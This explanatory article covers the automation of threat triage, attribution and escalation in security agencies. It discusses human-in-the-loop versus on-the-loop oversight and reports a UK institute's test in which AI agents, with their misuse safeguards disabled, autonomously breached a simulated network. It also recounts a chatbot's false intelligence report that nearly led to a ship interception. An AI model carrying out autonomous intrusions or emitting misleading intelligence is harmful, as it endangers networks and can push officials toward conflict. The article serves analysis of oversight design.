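# Automation of threat assessment and escalation decisions in security agencies

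## How agencies assess threats and decide on a response

A threat assessment is a judgement of who might do harm, how, how soon and how likely it is. Intelligence and security agencies write them about terrorist plots, troop movements, sabotage and intrusions into computer networks, and somebody else uses them to decide what to do. Agencies have been handing parts of this work to software. In *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official US advisory body, urged the country's agencies to go much further by automating every stage of intelligence work as far as possible and running all available data through AI systems before a human analyst reviews it.

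Agencies keep most of their working procedures secret, but their division of labour is better documented, at least for cyber incidents in the United States. The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), a presidential directive, sets it out. An invented case shows how the jobs fit together.

### A suspected intrusion at a power company

At three in the morning, a contractor's account logs in to a server on the network that controls a regional electricity company's substations. It copies some configuration files and logs out without damaging anything. Six steps separate that login from a government's response.

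**Collection** is the gathering of raw material. The company's own sensors recorded the login. A signals intelligence agency (in the United States, the National Security Agency) may have intercepted traffic between the company and a rented server abroad. A foreign intelligence service such as the CIA may have a source who has heard talk of interest in power grids, and the FBI, which handles domestic intelligence, can visit the company and copy its disks. Mistakes here are hard to repair. If the company deleted last month's logs, nobody at a later stage can find out how long the intruder has been inside.

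**Triage** means sorting incoming reports or alerts by urgency so that people look at the most serious first. The company's security staff triage their own alerts, and if they report the login, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps American organisations defend their networks, triages that report too. Ranking a real attack too low gives the intruder more time, while ranking a harmless alert too high can leave analysts spending a night investigating a contractor who misread a time zone. The second error is common because real attacks are rare among all alerts. CISA must also do this work while rebuilding after staffing cuts, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*.

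**Assessment** comes next, and it is difficult here because a spy, an extortionist about to lock the company's machines, and a saboteur preparing a blackout for next winter would all copy configuration files. Analysts at the intelligence agencies weigh these explanations, with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leading intelligence support. They also compare the evidence with lists of signs that tend to precede an attack, a practice called "indications and warning". Mistaking spying for sabotage would make the government prepare for an attack that nobody has planned, while the opposite error could leave a region without power.

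**Attribution** is deciding who carried out a cyber operation, with a stated level of confidence. A wrong attribution can punish a bystander and leave the culprit free to try again. The directive gives this job to the Justice Department, acting through the FBI and a joint investigative task force, because a serious incident will often involve at least the possibility of a foreign state. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) separates three questions that are often conflated: which machine the intrusion came from, which person operated it, and which party bears ultimate responsibility. Investigators at the power company might trace the rented server in a day, never learn who was typing, and still have to say whether a government gave the order. They draw on technical forensics, human sources, intercepts, history and geopolitics, but Lin holds that the victim will still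 face some factual uncertainty on all three questions.

Governments often fail to meet the standard of stating their level of confidence in public. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a paper from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that states gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few of their official accusations. Their private assessments may be more careful.

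**The choice of response** belongs to political leaders. The Cyber Response Group, a committee of officials, coordinates policy and supports the senior committees of the National Security Council, which the President chairs. The options range from quietly removing the intruder, through public accusation, indictments and sanctions, to a cyber operation against the intruder's servers or, at the extreme, military force. Too mild a response may invite another attempt, while too strong a one may start a conflict over a minor theft of data.

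**Action** then falls to several bodies at once. The company disconnects the server and suspends the contractor's account. This is containment, which means stopping an intrusion from spreading, usually by cutting off machines or accounts on one's own network. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, leads on technical help. The military's Cyber Command would normally carry out any operation on networks abroad. Careless containment can cut the company's engineers off from their own substations, and a careless operation abroad can disable a server that a hospital in a third country also uses.

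Real incidents are less orderly than this. Under the directive, agencies investigate, give technical help and supply intelligence at the same time, so the company may disconnect its server days before anyone can identify who was using it.

### Four degrees of automation

Machines can take part in any of these steps to different degrees. Some only *sort* material by ranking or filtering it, and a person decides what it means and what to do. Others *recommend* an answer, such as "disconnect this server", which a person accepts or rejects. Some *act unless a person stops them*, for example by disconnecting the server after sixty seconds if no one objects. Others *act alone*, either too fast for anyone to object or with nobody watching.

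The largest gap is between a system that recommends an action and one that acts unless stopped. The two are adjacent on the ten-level scale of automation that engineers have long used: at level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that the human's role changes in kind between these levels. An arrangement in which the action cannot happen until a person approves it is called "human in the loop", and one in which it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it is usually called "human on the loop". If the duty officer at the power company falls asleep, the server stays connected under the first arrangement and goes offline under the second.

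People can still influence a machine that acts alone, but they have to do so before it acts. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, which works too quickly for the driver to correct, although someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. A power company can likewise decide in advance that its software may cut off office laptops but never a machine that controls a substation.

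Public descriptions of these systems suggest the following placement for the case. It is a rough guide, since agencies do not publish their settings.

| Step | What the machine may do | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensors choose which data to keep and send | Acts alone, within preset rules |
| Triage | Software ranks alerts and flags items for review | Sorts |
| Assessment | Software finds patterns, summarises and drafts | Recommends |
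| Attribution | Software matches the intrusion with past ones | Sorts or recommends |
| Choice of response | Software offers courses of action | Recommends at most |
| Action on one's own network | Scripts isolate machines and accounts | Acts unless stopped, sometimes alone |
| Action on networks abroad | Software helps to plan and carry out an operation | Recommends; leaders approve |

Automation goes furthest at the two ends of the chain, collection and defensive action. Agencies automate defensive action for speed. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes scripted "playbooks" that carry out a response on their own and pass complex cases to an analyst, and it objects that requiring a human decision every time slows operations down. Automated collection attracts less attention, although no one later in the chain can review a sensor's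 decision to discard a record. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence expected "smart" sensors to do this kind of filtering in the field, where bandwidth is limited.

### Escalation and Kahn's ladder

The worst result of a wrong judgment is a wider conflict. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a line. Because each side decides for itself where that line is, two governments can honestly disagree about whether anyone has crossed it.

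The standard picture of the process comes from Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who made his name at the RAND Corporation. His book *On Escalation* (1965) set out a ladder of 44 rungs. The Harvard Crimson (1965), reviewing it, described the bottom rung as an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the top one as "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal. Prospect magazine lists some of the rungs between:

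- Rung 4: confrontation of wills
- Rung 9: dramatic military confrontations
- Rung 12: large conventional war
- Rung 15: "barely nuclear war", which both sides might treat as an accident or a limited episode

As late as rung 38, after many strikes on missile silos, Kahn thought the two sides might still spare each other's cities.

Kahn meant the escalation ladder to show that leaders keep having choices. In a passage that the Hudson Institute reprints, he wrote of many paths from a low-level crisis to all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed". He also grouped the rungs between thresholds, and the thresholds matter more than the rungs. For example, Daniel Post, a professor at the US Naval War College, told Prospect that in the war in Ukraine more air sorties would hardly count as escalation, but Russian strikes on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine would.

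The historian Lawrence Freedman told the magazine that the ladder is "too neat", and there are good reasons to agree. It implies that both sides see the same rungs in the same order, yet Kahn drew up a quite different ladder for the Soviets. It also implies that states escalate deliberately, when they can do so by accident. Thomas Schelling, Kahn's colleague at RAND, preferred the image of a curved slope that gets steeper towards a chasm, where nobody knows exactly when they will lose their footing. The ladder dates from 1965 and has no rung for an intruder who has gained access to a power grid but not yet done anything. Researchers still find it useful. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) adapted it into 30 options for simulated nuclear crises between language models, which are AI systems trained on text.

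Inadvertent escalation is escalation caused by an act that one side did not expect the other to see as crossing a line. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation. A far more serious case came in the autumn of 1950, when American-led forces advanced through North Korea believing that China would stay out. China sent in its army, and the war went on for more than two years.

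An accident is different because nobody intended the act, but the other side may be unable to tell the difference. Payne's simulation includes such accidents. The program occasionally replaces a player's move with a more violent one, and only that player knows it was an accident.

How often any of this leads to war is disputed. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that history has few examples of wars that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a fair check on the more alarming scenarios, but leaders in full control of their decisions can still misunderstand what they are deciding. China, for example, deliberately authorised its intervention in Korea after the United States had crossed a Chinese red line without realising it.

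### How a judgement low in the chain can settle the choice at the top

In the power company case, people decide how the country will respond. But suppose the triage software gives the login its highest score because the rented server resembles one that a foreign military service used two years ago. The analyst on shift opens a file containing the score, the resemblance and a few other incidents that the software has grouped with this one. She writes that a foreign state is probably preparing an attack on the grid, which is reasonable given what she has seen. Her sentence then goes into a summary, and later into a summary of that summary, either of which may omit the word "probably".

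The label affects what happens next. Under the directive, an incident is "significant" if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to, for example, national security, foreign relations or the economy. Preparation for an attack on the grid almost certainly meets that test, though copied files may not. If the incident is significant and the company's failure could be catastrophic for a region, the directive requires the lead agencies to form a joint coordination group, and the case starts moving up to the White House.

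How an agency labels an intrusion largely determines which options officials discuss. If the intruder is a criminal, the police handle it. Governments spy on one another constantly and usually answer spying with protests and expulsions. They treat an attack as far more serious. The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials have promised to treat a significant cyberattack like an attack by land, sea, air or space, and that the United States reserved the right in a 2011 strategy to use "all necessary means" in reply. If officials have an hour, they will spend it on how to answer the attack. They are much less likely to reopen the question of whether there is one, and few of them could interpret the server logs themselves.

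Agencies also decide in advance what to report to their leaders. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, reported on guidance for CISA staff on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond. No director can read every alert, so someone else has to judge what matters before the director sees anything. Baum and Laux cite a ruling on a similar problem in consumer lending, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself amount to an automated decision.

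One safeguard in the chain is that different agencies lead on investigation, technical help and intelligence, so a sceptical official can ask each of the three for the basis of its assessment. This check is more useful if the agencies reached their views separately. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgement alongside a machine from people whose judgement takes shape through it. If all three agencies started from the same ranked list, their views are closer to one opinion than to three. Automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, would weaken the check further.

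Specialists disagree about how far automation should go. Some argue that agencies should automate for speed, because an intruder working at machine speed will have finished before a committee can meet. Others argue that people should keep making escalation decisions, and make them slowly, because delay gives each side a chance to discover that it has misread the other. A third group wants machines to advise at every step while a person makes each decision and is accountable for it.

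## How intelligence agencies use AI to assess threats

Most of what outsiders know about AI in threat assessment comes from officials' speeches. The FBI is a partial exception because its parent department, the Department of Justice, publishes an inventory of its AI uses, and journalists have obtained some of the bureau's internal emails. The FBI's system for sorting tips therefore gives the clearest view of what these tools do in practice.

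### Tips from the public at the FBI

The FBI's National Threat Operations Center, in West Virginia, collects tips from all 56 field offices on subjects from terrorism to theft. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the bureau received an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day, and that the single-day record had just passed 7,000.

Since September 2019, the FBI has scored phone and electronic tips with software called Complaint Lead Value Probability. According to the Department of Justice, the software uses the synopsis of a phone call, or the text of an electronic tip, to calculate the probability that the tip has "lead value". A tip has lead value if, for example, it contains a threat to life, or leads staff to refer the matter to another agency or draft a Guardian (an entry in the FBI's threat-tracking system).

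The model learned from records produced by human reviewers of earlier complaints. Cynthia Kaiser, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said in 2024 that it drew on the expertise of people who had taken tips for years, FedScoop reported. Suppose one caller says that her nephew has bought a rifle and named a school, and another complains about a fake lottery. The synopsis of the first call should score higher because it resembles many that reviewers have passed on. But the score predicts how an experienced reviewer would treat the tip, not whether the nephew will attack anyone. If reviewers used to dismiss some kinds of warning too readily, the model has probably learned to do the same.

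The FBI puts the highest-scoring threat tips first in line for human review, according to a version of the inventory quoted in FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips*. This sorting is the lowest of the four degrees of automation. Jacqueline Maguire, who led the bureau's science and technology branch, said "we continue to have a human assess every tip".

By contrast, people direct so many social media posts to the FBI that only those scoring above a set threshold go forward for review. The Department of Justice's entry mentions no human check on the rest. In effect, the software screens out those posts on its own, using a threshold that people chose beforehand. Maguire's assurance could still be accurate if the FBI counts a post as a tip only after it passes the threshold.

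Even for ordinary tips, the score may have done more than set the order in which staff reviewed them. In emails that FedScoop obtained, an FBI computer specialist discussed algorithms from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. The specialist pointed to two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow" and warned colleagues not to expect the algorithm to catch everything. In the same message, the specialist predicted that staff would save work by no longer reviewing "junk tips" several times. This probably means that fewer people would look at a tip with a low score. The FBI blacked out how reviewers had marked the two tips, along with much of a section on scores, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the misses were or whether the bureau changed the design. Its 2020 privacy assessment of the tips database does not mention AI.

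By 2024 the software was also used for a second check on tips. Kaiser told a conference that after a person had reviewed a tip and flagged it one way or another, language-processing models checked the synopsis for anything staff had missed. This is safer than using the software to close tips early, because it can only add to what a person has found.

In May 2026, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, described a larger role for AI. In an op-ed summarised in Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026), he wrote that AI tools now transcribe calls, draft a summary of the threat, compare it with other open threats in the bureau's database and give every tip a lead value. Two years earlier, Kaiser had said that a person would always take down what callers reported. A person may still answer the phone, but AI now drafts the summary. If the scoring tool still works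 from summaries, a detail missing from the AI's draft could lower a tip's place in the queue before an examiner sees it.

Translation raises a similar problem. Patel wrote that current models translate with 80% accuracy, which lets linguists concentrate on the other 20%. But linguists can do that only if they can tell which 20% is wrong. The bureau was more careful with messages from ANOM, an encrypted phone service that it secretly ran to catch criminals. According to the Department of Justice, staff marked every machine-translated item as such, and linguists then checked the material for accuracy.

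### Patel's claim that AI stopped school attacks

Patel said on Sean Hannity's podcast in May 2026 that the FBI had stopped a "school massacre" in North Carolina after using AI to triage a tip. He also said that the bureau had prevented a school shooting in New York. The Jerusalem Post reported that the New York tip came from private companies building the FBI's AI infrastructure, so that case offers little evidence about software that ranks tips from the public.

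Patel's own word is the only support for both claims. Landes, in *FBI Director Kash Patel Claims AI Stopped School Shootings*, found no independent confirmation of either. Even if the North Carolina plot were confirmed, that would not show that the software prevented an attack. Somebody sent the FBI a warning, and software may have moved it up the queue, but its effect depends on when an examiner would have reached the warning without it. The claim is plausible, since an urgent tip can easily be missed among several thousand a day, but there is too little public evidence to count it as a success.

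The FBI had been using its AI scoring tool for more than five years when Kash Patel took office. He was therefore wrong to say on the podcast that "AI was never used at the FBI till we got there," as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel credits AI with stopping attacks* (2026). Auditors from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the bureau was in the early stages of integrating AI and already had an AI policy, an ethics council and an inventory of uses.

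### Intercepts at the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) also has more material than its staff can read. It collects foreign communications and electronic signals from radars and weapons systems. In September 2026 David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, said the agency was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more". According to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, he expected analysts to use AI soon to evaluate scattered pieces of information, work that can now take days or weeks.

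Imbordino was mostly describing a plan. The report of his remarks names no system and gives no score, threshold or approval step comparable to those at the FBI. If the NSA carries out the plan, software will sort the material and flag anomalies, and analysts will interpret them.

Analysts have the harder task of explaining anomalies, which are only departures from the usual pattern. A radar might start transmitting on a new frequency because its owner is preparing an attack, holding an exercise or replacing a broken part. Software can detect the change without determining which explanation is correct.

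### Drafting at the CIA

The CIA intends to have software help with the explanation as well. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, set out the plan on 9 April 2026 at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit focused on technology and national security. Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. According to Politico's report, reposted by Simple News Channel (2026), the agency tested these projects, which included translation and the processing of large datasets. The figure therefore shows how widely the CIA is experimenting, but gives little idea of how many tools its officers rely on.

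Ellis also announced that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts of this report differ on the most important point, which is how much people had to do with it:

- Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* has the agency using AI "to generate an intelligence report".
- SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host's own summary, calls the report "AI-assisted".
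- Politico called it "autonomous", which became "fully autonomous" in The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.
- Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report written "without human involvement".

The weaker descriptions are more likely to be right. In Politico, "autonomous" is the reporter's word, not a quotation from Ellis. Defense One does quote Ellis using the word, but in a prediction that the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade. The host of the event also had no obvious reason to play down the achievement. A model probably wrote most or all of the text after people gave it a task and some material. How much they corrected and who approved the result are not public.

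*The Silent Revolution* (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026), an attendee's account, calls the first AI-generated report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs spies. That directorate mainly passes on what its sources have reported, while a separate directorate assesses what the information means. If the attendee is right, the report may have been closer to a write-up of collected information than to a judgement about a threat. This remains uncertain because it rests on a single source with a rather breathless tone.

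Ellis was clearer about the "AI coworkers" that the CIA plans to build into all its analytic platforms within a couple of years. They will help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity, flag trends and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards. Key judgements are the short conclusions at the front of an assessment, and often the only part that an official reads. Tradecraft standards are the rules for writing assessments, such as describing the quality of sources, stating uncertainty and separating evidence from opinion.

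Language models seem well suited to checking drafts against such rules. In the power company case, a checker that compared each summary with the original could flag a missing "probably", and the analyst could restore it in seconds. A false alarm would waste very little of her time.

Using AI to draft key judgements is more delicate. Ellis said that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but deciding what the key judgements are is a large part of an analyst's thinking. An analyst who starts from a finished sentence has to notice what is wrong with it, and may never consider an explanation that the model left out. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in June 2026, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, and that models also produce many convincing but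 wrong hypotheses.

Officially, the CIA's AI "coworkers" would only make recommendations. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that humans would still be "looped into the process", and Ellis promised that human beings would make the "key decisions". His ten-year plan may change this, because officers would manage teams of AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools to take actions over many steps. An officer who supervises a dozen agents cannot approve every search and sentence, so the agents would have to do much of the work without her prior approval, though she could stop them. The Legal Tech Monitor account calls this a move from "human-in-the-loop" to "human-on-the-loop", though that is its own description of the plan.

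### Ratcliffe on risk

In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, a speech given on 30 June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency will take "smart risks", experiment and correct its course as it goes, because no approach to new technology is free of risk (Ratcliffe, 2026). Buying a new tool and checking its security often took three years or more, by which time the tool was out of date. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and Ratcliffe said it had made nearly 400 in half a year.

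Ratcliffe also set a limit, saying that good intelligence will always need good judgement and that "only people can decide which path to follow". This is compatible with his earlier statement if people can correct a tool's mistakes before anyone acts on them. That is reasonable to expect with a clumsy translation, which a linguist can redo the next day, but harder to rely on in a crisis, when the people reading a report may be ready to act on it within hours.

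In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship but stood down once officials traced the claim to an analyst's AI chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. CNN broke the story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it had "almost started a war", according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

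CNN based the story on four anonymous sources and did not specify what the ship was really carrying. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately comment. If the account is right, the chatbot had no power to act and at most recommended an answer, which reached others only through an analyst. The error still went into a report that circulated across the military. Officials caught it before anyone boarded the ship, but forces were already preparing to act on it.

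Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued at the SCSP event that analysts should be free to experiment broadly with AI as long as policymakers do not see the unrefined output. This would let an agency learn from a tool's errors with little harm. The approach only works if someone can tell refined output from unrefined, which is difficult when a chatbot's first draft already reads like a finished report.

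### Warning of attacks, and other agencies

AI could also help with indications and warning. Fortune (2024) reported that Rhombus Power, a technology company, says it alerts government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches and Chinese space operations. The company declined to name those customers. Without a record of its alerts, including the false ones, outsiders cannot judge how much warning it provides, because frequent alerts could precede every launch by chance.

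Interest in the idea goes well beyond one vendor. SCSP and the Center for Emerging Technology and Security, a British research centre, wrote *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a report that SCSP's staff presented to journalists at the Defense Writers Group (2025). Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* separates what language models could already do, such as combining sources and writing summaries, from what was still "largely aspirational", including systems that would anticipate geopolitical shifts on their own with high accuracy. That assessment dates from early in the second Trump administration, and models have improved greatly since then. An agency may now have such a system, but none of the officials quoted here has claimed to have one.

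Other agencies' AI tools are known publicly mostly by name and brief description. SCSP's account of its event mentions ChatDIA, which American commands can deploy in as little as three months, and Osiris, which analysts use to sort public data from around the world and spot information missing from public disclosures. Semafor reported that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was using AI by 2024. Sir Richard Moore, its former chief, said at the SCSP event that AI shortens the time between picking up information on a battlefield and acting on it. None of these descriptions is detailed enough to show who checks the output.

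### What remains secret

The FBI uses AI in far more ways than its public list shows. The bureau disclosed 50 uses in January 2026. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that its chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, put the number of approved uses at 139 in August. Patel said in October that the total had passed 140, according to Casiano's *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* (2026). Part of the gap exists because the list comes out only once a year, and part may be deliberate. The Department of Justice said in a notice accompanying its 2024 *AI Inventory* that it had withheld some information as sensitive to law enforcement, and FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the department also called its 2025 list incomplete.

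The most useful missing facts are about performance. For the tip-scoring tool, these include the threshold for social media posts, the share of posts that fall below it, and the number of real threats the software has ranked too low. The Department of Justice reports that the FBI can test the tool's code and audit its performance, so the FBI may have measured some of this, but it has not published the results. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told FedScoop that the public should also be able to check whether the tool repeatedly prioritizes tips about certain kinds of people.

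When the FBI published its list in January, it had not completed the required risk-management steps for any of the nine "high-impact" AI uses it had in operation. The Department of Justice then missed the April deadline for completing them. Noyes said that a review board handles the testing of each use and that the bureau sends some tools "back to the drawing board", but outsiders cannot see which ones passed.

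It is also often unclear which model an agency is using, and the model may change at short notice. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its tools. Ellis said that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain it and would spread its work across several suppliers. The FBI builds its tools so that staff can replace one model with another, which Noyes called "plug and play". This helps an agency keep working if it loses a supplier. However, two models can produce different interpretations of the same intercept, so the agency has to repeat its accuracy tests whenever it switches models.

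## The case for faster, more automated response

Supporters of faster automation argue that human approval can take longer than an attack. If an intruder needs five minutes to ruin a network and a duty officer needs ten to approve a countermeasure, the countermeasure will come too late. Many apply the same reasoning beyond networks. They argue that a government that understands a crisis before its rival can choose a response while the rival is still working out what is happening. Military planners call this "decision advantage".

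The heads of Western cyber agencies have made the most urgent case for faster response. On 22 June 2026, six officials from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected the most advanced AI models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They said adversaries were already using AI to move faster and that "defenders must do the same". The officials told company leaders to assume breaches would occur and focus on containing them quickly.

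Most of the officials' practical advice was about making break-ins harder by patching faster, replacing old systems and limiting who can log in to what. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new, and they did not ask anyone to remove human approval.

At the CIA, Ratcliffe has argued for speed more broadly. In his June speech he compared the capabilities of the leading AI models to "digital nuclear weapons" and complained that the agency's culture too often put process ahead of speed. "We have to move fast," he said. "We have to be aggressive." One of his examples was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, whom American special forces seized within four minutes of landing. But Ratcliffe was mainly talking about how quickly the CIA buys and adopts technology, and he did not propose letting software choose a response.

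The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted agencies to distribute intelligence "at machine speed", in formats that other systems could take in without human help. It also asked them to weigh the technical risks of new tools against the operational risks of falling behind. That comparison is the best point in the argument for speed, because delay has consequences too. If an officer spends ten minutes considering a request, an intruder has ten more minutes to work.

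### How fast attackers move

Attackers now hand their access to a second group much sooner after a first break-in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins.

In these hand-offs, one criminal group specialises in breaking in, for example through malicious advertisements, and another does the damage, often by locking the victim's files and demanding a ransom. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection, so the second group has its tools in place almost at once.

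The figure therefore does not measure how long the criminals take to steal or lock anything. Mandiant advises defenders to treat minor malware alerts as urgent and clean up before a person in the second group starts working inside the network, which is possible only if some time remains. The pattern is also uncommon, though it rose from 4% of Mandiant's investigations in 2022 to 9% in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

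Other intruders are slow. Across all of Mandiant's cases, the median time an intruder spent inside a network before anyone noticed rose from 11 days to 14, and in espionage cases it was 122 days. Kutscher describes criminals who aim for immediate impact and spies who aim to stay as long as possible.

Google's marketing draws stronger conclusions from the 22-second figure than this evidence supports. Google Cloud (2026) told government customers that the figure makes "human-speed triage obsolete". Ron Bushar, a Google security executive, inferred from it that a large or growing majority of attacks have some AI component, according to *Securing the government mission*, a GovExec article sponsored by Google. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. A simpler explanation for the faster hand-offs is that the two groups now arrange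 them beforehand.

A security team that left a minor malware alert until morning used to have a fair chance of dealing with it before anyone exploited the infection. That chance is now much smaller, which is a good reason to automate triage and perhaps the isolation of a single infected laptop.

AI has since become more common in real attacks. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes statement, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using ready-made software, originally designed to test defences, that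 directs AI agents to attack a target. The agents search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. They can take minutes to find a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years. They are also easy to detect, at least for now, and the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

### The UK test of AI attackers

The best evidence of what AI attackers can do alone comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI had spent five months building the network and had left no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded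 in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain control of the Windows systems in the company's research division. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several conditions that made this easier:

- The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
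- Automated protection software was running, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion.
- One of Windows' own defences was off, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in setting up a router let the models pose as machines already inside the network.

The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. That makes it unlike most companies' networks, although many of those are probably less well defended.

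The test shows a rapid gain in ability. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote of the new simulation. The Five Eyes officials' timescale of months looks justified.

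The test offers much less support for the claim that attackers are too fast for people. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Ten minutes is about 1% of the median. A competent night shift would have had plenty of time to intervene if it had noticed the intrusion. The costs are more worrying, because the median run cost $168 and the fastest about $50, so an attacker could afford to run hundreds at once.

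### The attacker's clock and the defender's clock

In the earlier example of the power company, let *T* be the time from the intruder's login to serious harm. The company needs time to detect the intrusion (*D*), get approval (*A*) and cut off the machine (*C*). It stops the attack if *D + A + C* is less than *T*. The approval step therefore changes the outcome when *D + C* is less than *T* but *D + A + C* is not.

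Suppose the company takes 4 minutes to detect an attack, 10 to approve the cut-off and 1 to carry it out. It needs 15 minutes in total, or 5 without the approval step. The first two attacks below are hypothetical, and the third uses the fastest time from the UK test.

| Attack | Time to serious harm | Automatic cut-off (5 minutes) | Cut-off after approval (15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script wipes the first server it reaches | 3 minutes | Too late | Too late |
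| Criminals lock files with tools already in place | 12 minutes | Stopped | Too late |
| An AI agent works its way through the network | 5 hours 18 minutes | Stopped | Stopped |

Approval changes the result only for attacks that take between 5 and 15 minutes, because faster attacks succeed and slower ones fail whether or not approval is required. Approval is also irrelevant when a spy goes unnoticed for 122 days, because nearly all of the delay is in detection. Mandiant's figure of 22 seconds does not show how many real attacks fall within the ten-minute range, because it measures a different interval.

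Supporters of automation can fairly reply that ten minutes is optimistic. If the officer is asleep and takes two hours to answer, every attack that takes between 5 minutes and about two hours succeeds because of the approval rule. Attackers can also create a queue by starting many intrusions at once. If one officer spends ten minutes on each, the company would cut off the 32nd machine after 325 minutes, too late to stop even the AI agent in the table. The queue is a better argument for automation than the 22 seconds, because it requires only large numbers of cheap attacks, which the UK test suggests are now possible.

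The table leaves out false alarms. In ten minutes the officer can phone the contractor and learn that he misread a time zone, whereas software that cuts him off at once may interrupt urgent repairs. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, makes this point in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), even though the head of his agency signed the Five Eyes statement. Martin reports his argument that an attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds and usually loses little when it fails. Defensive software often gets no such signal, and a wrong move can bring down the live systems it works on. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack that took down their systems and a botched defence that did the same.

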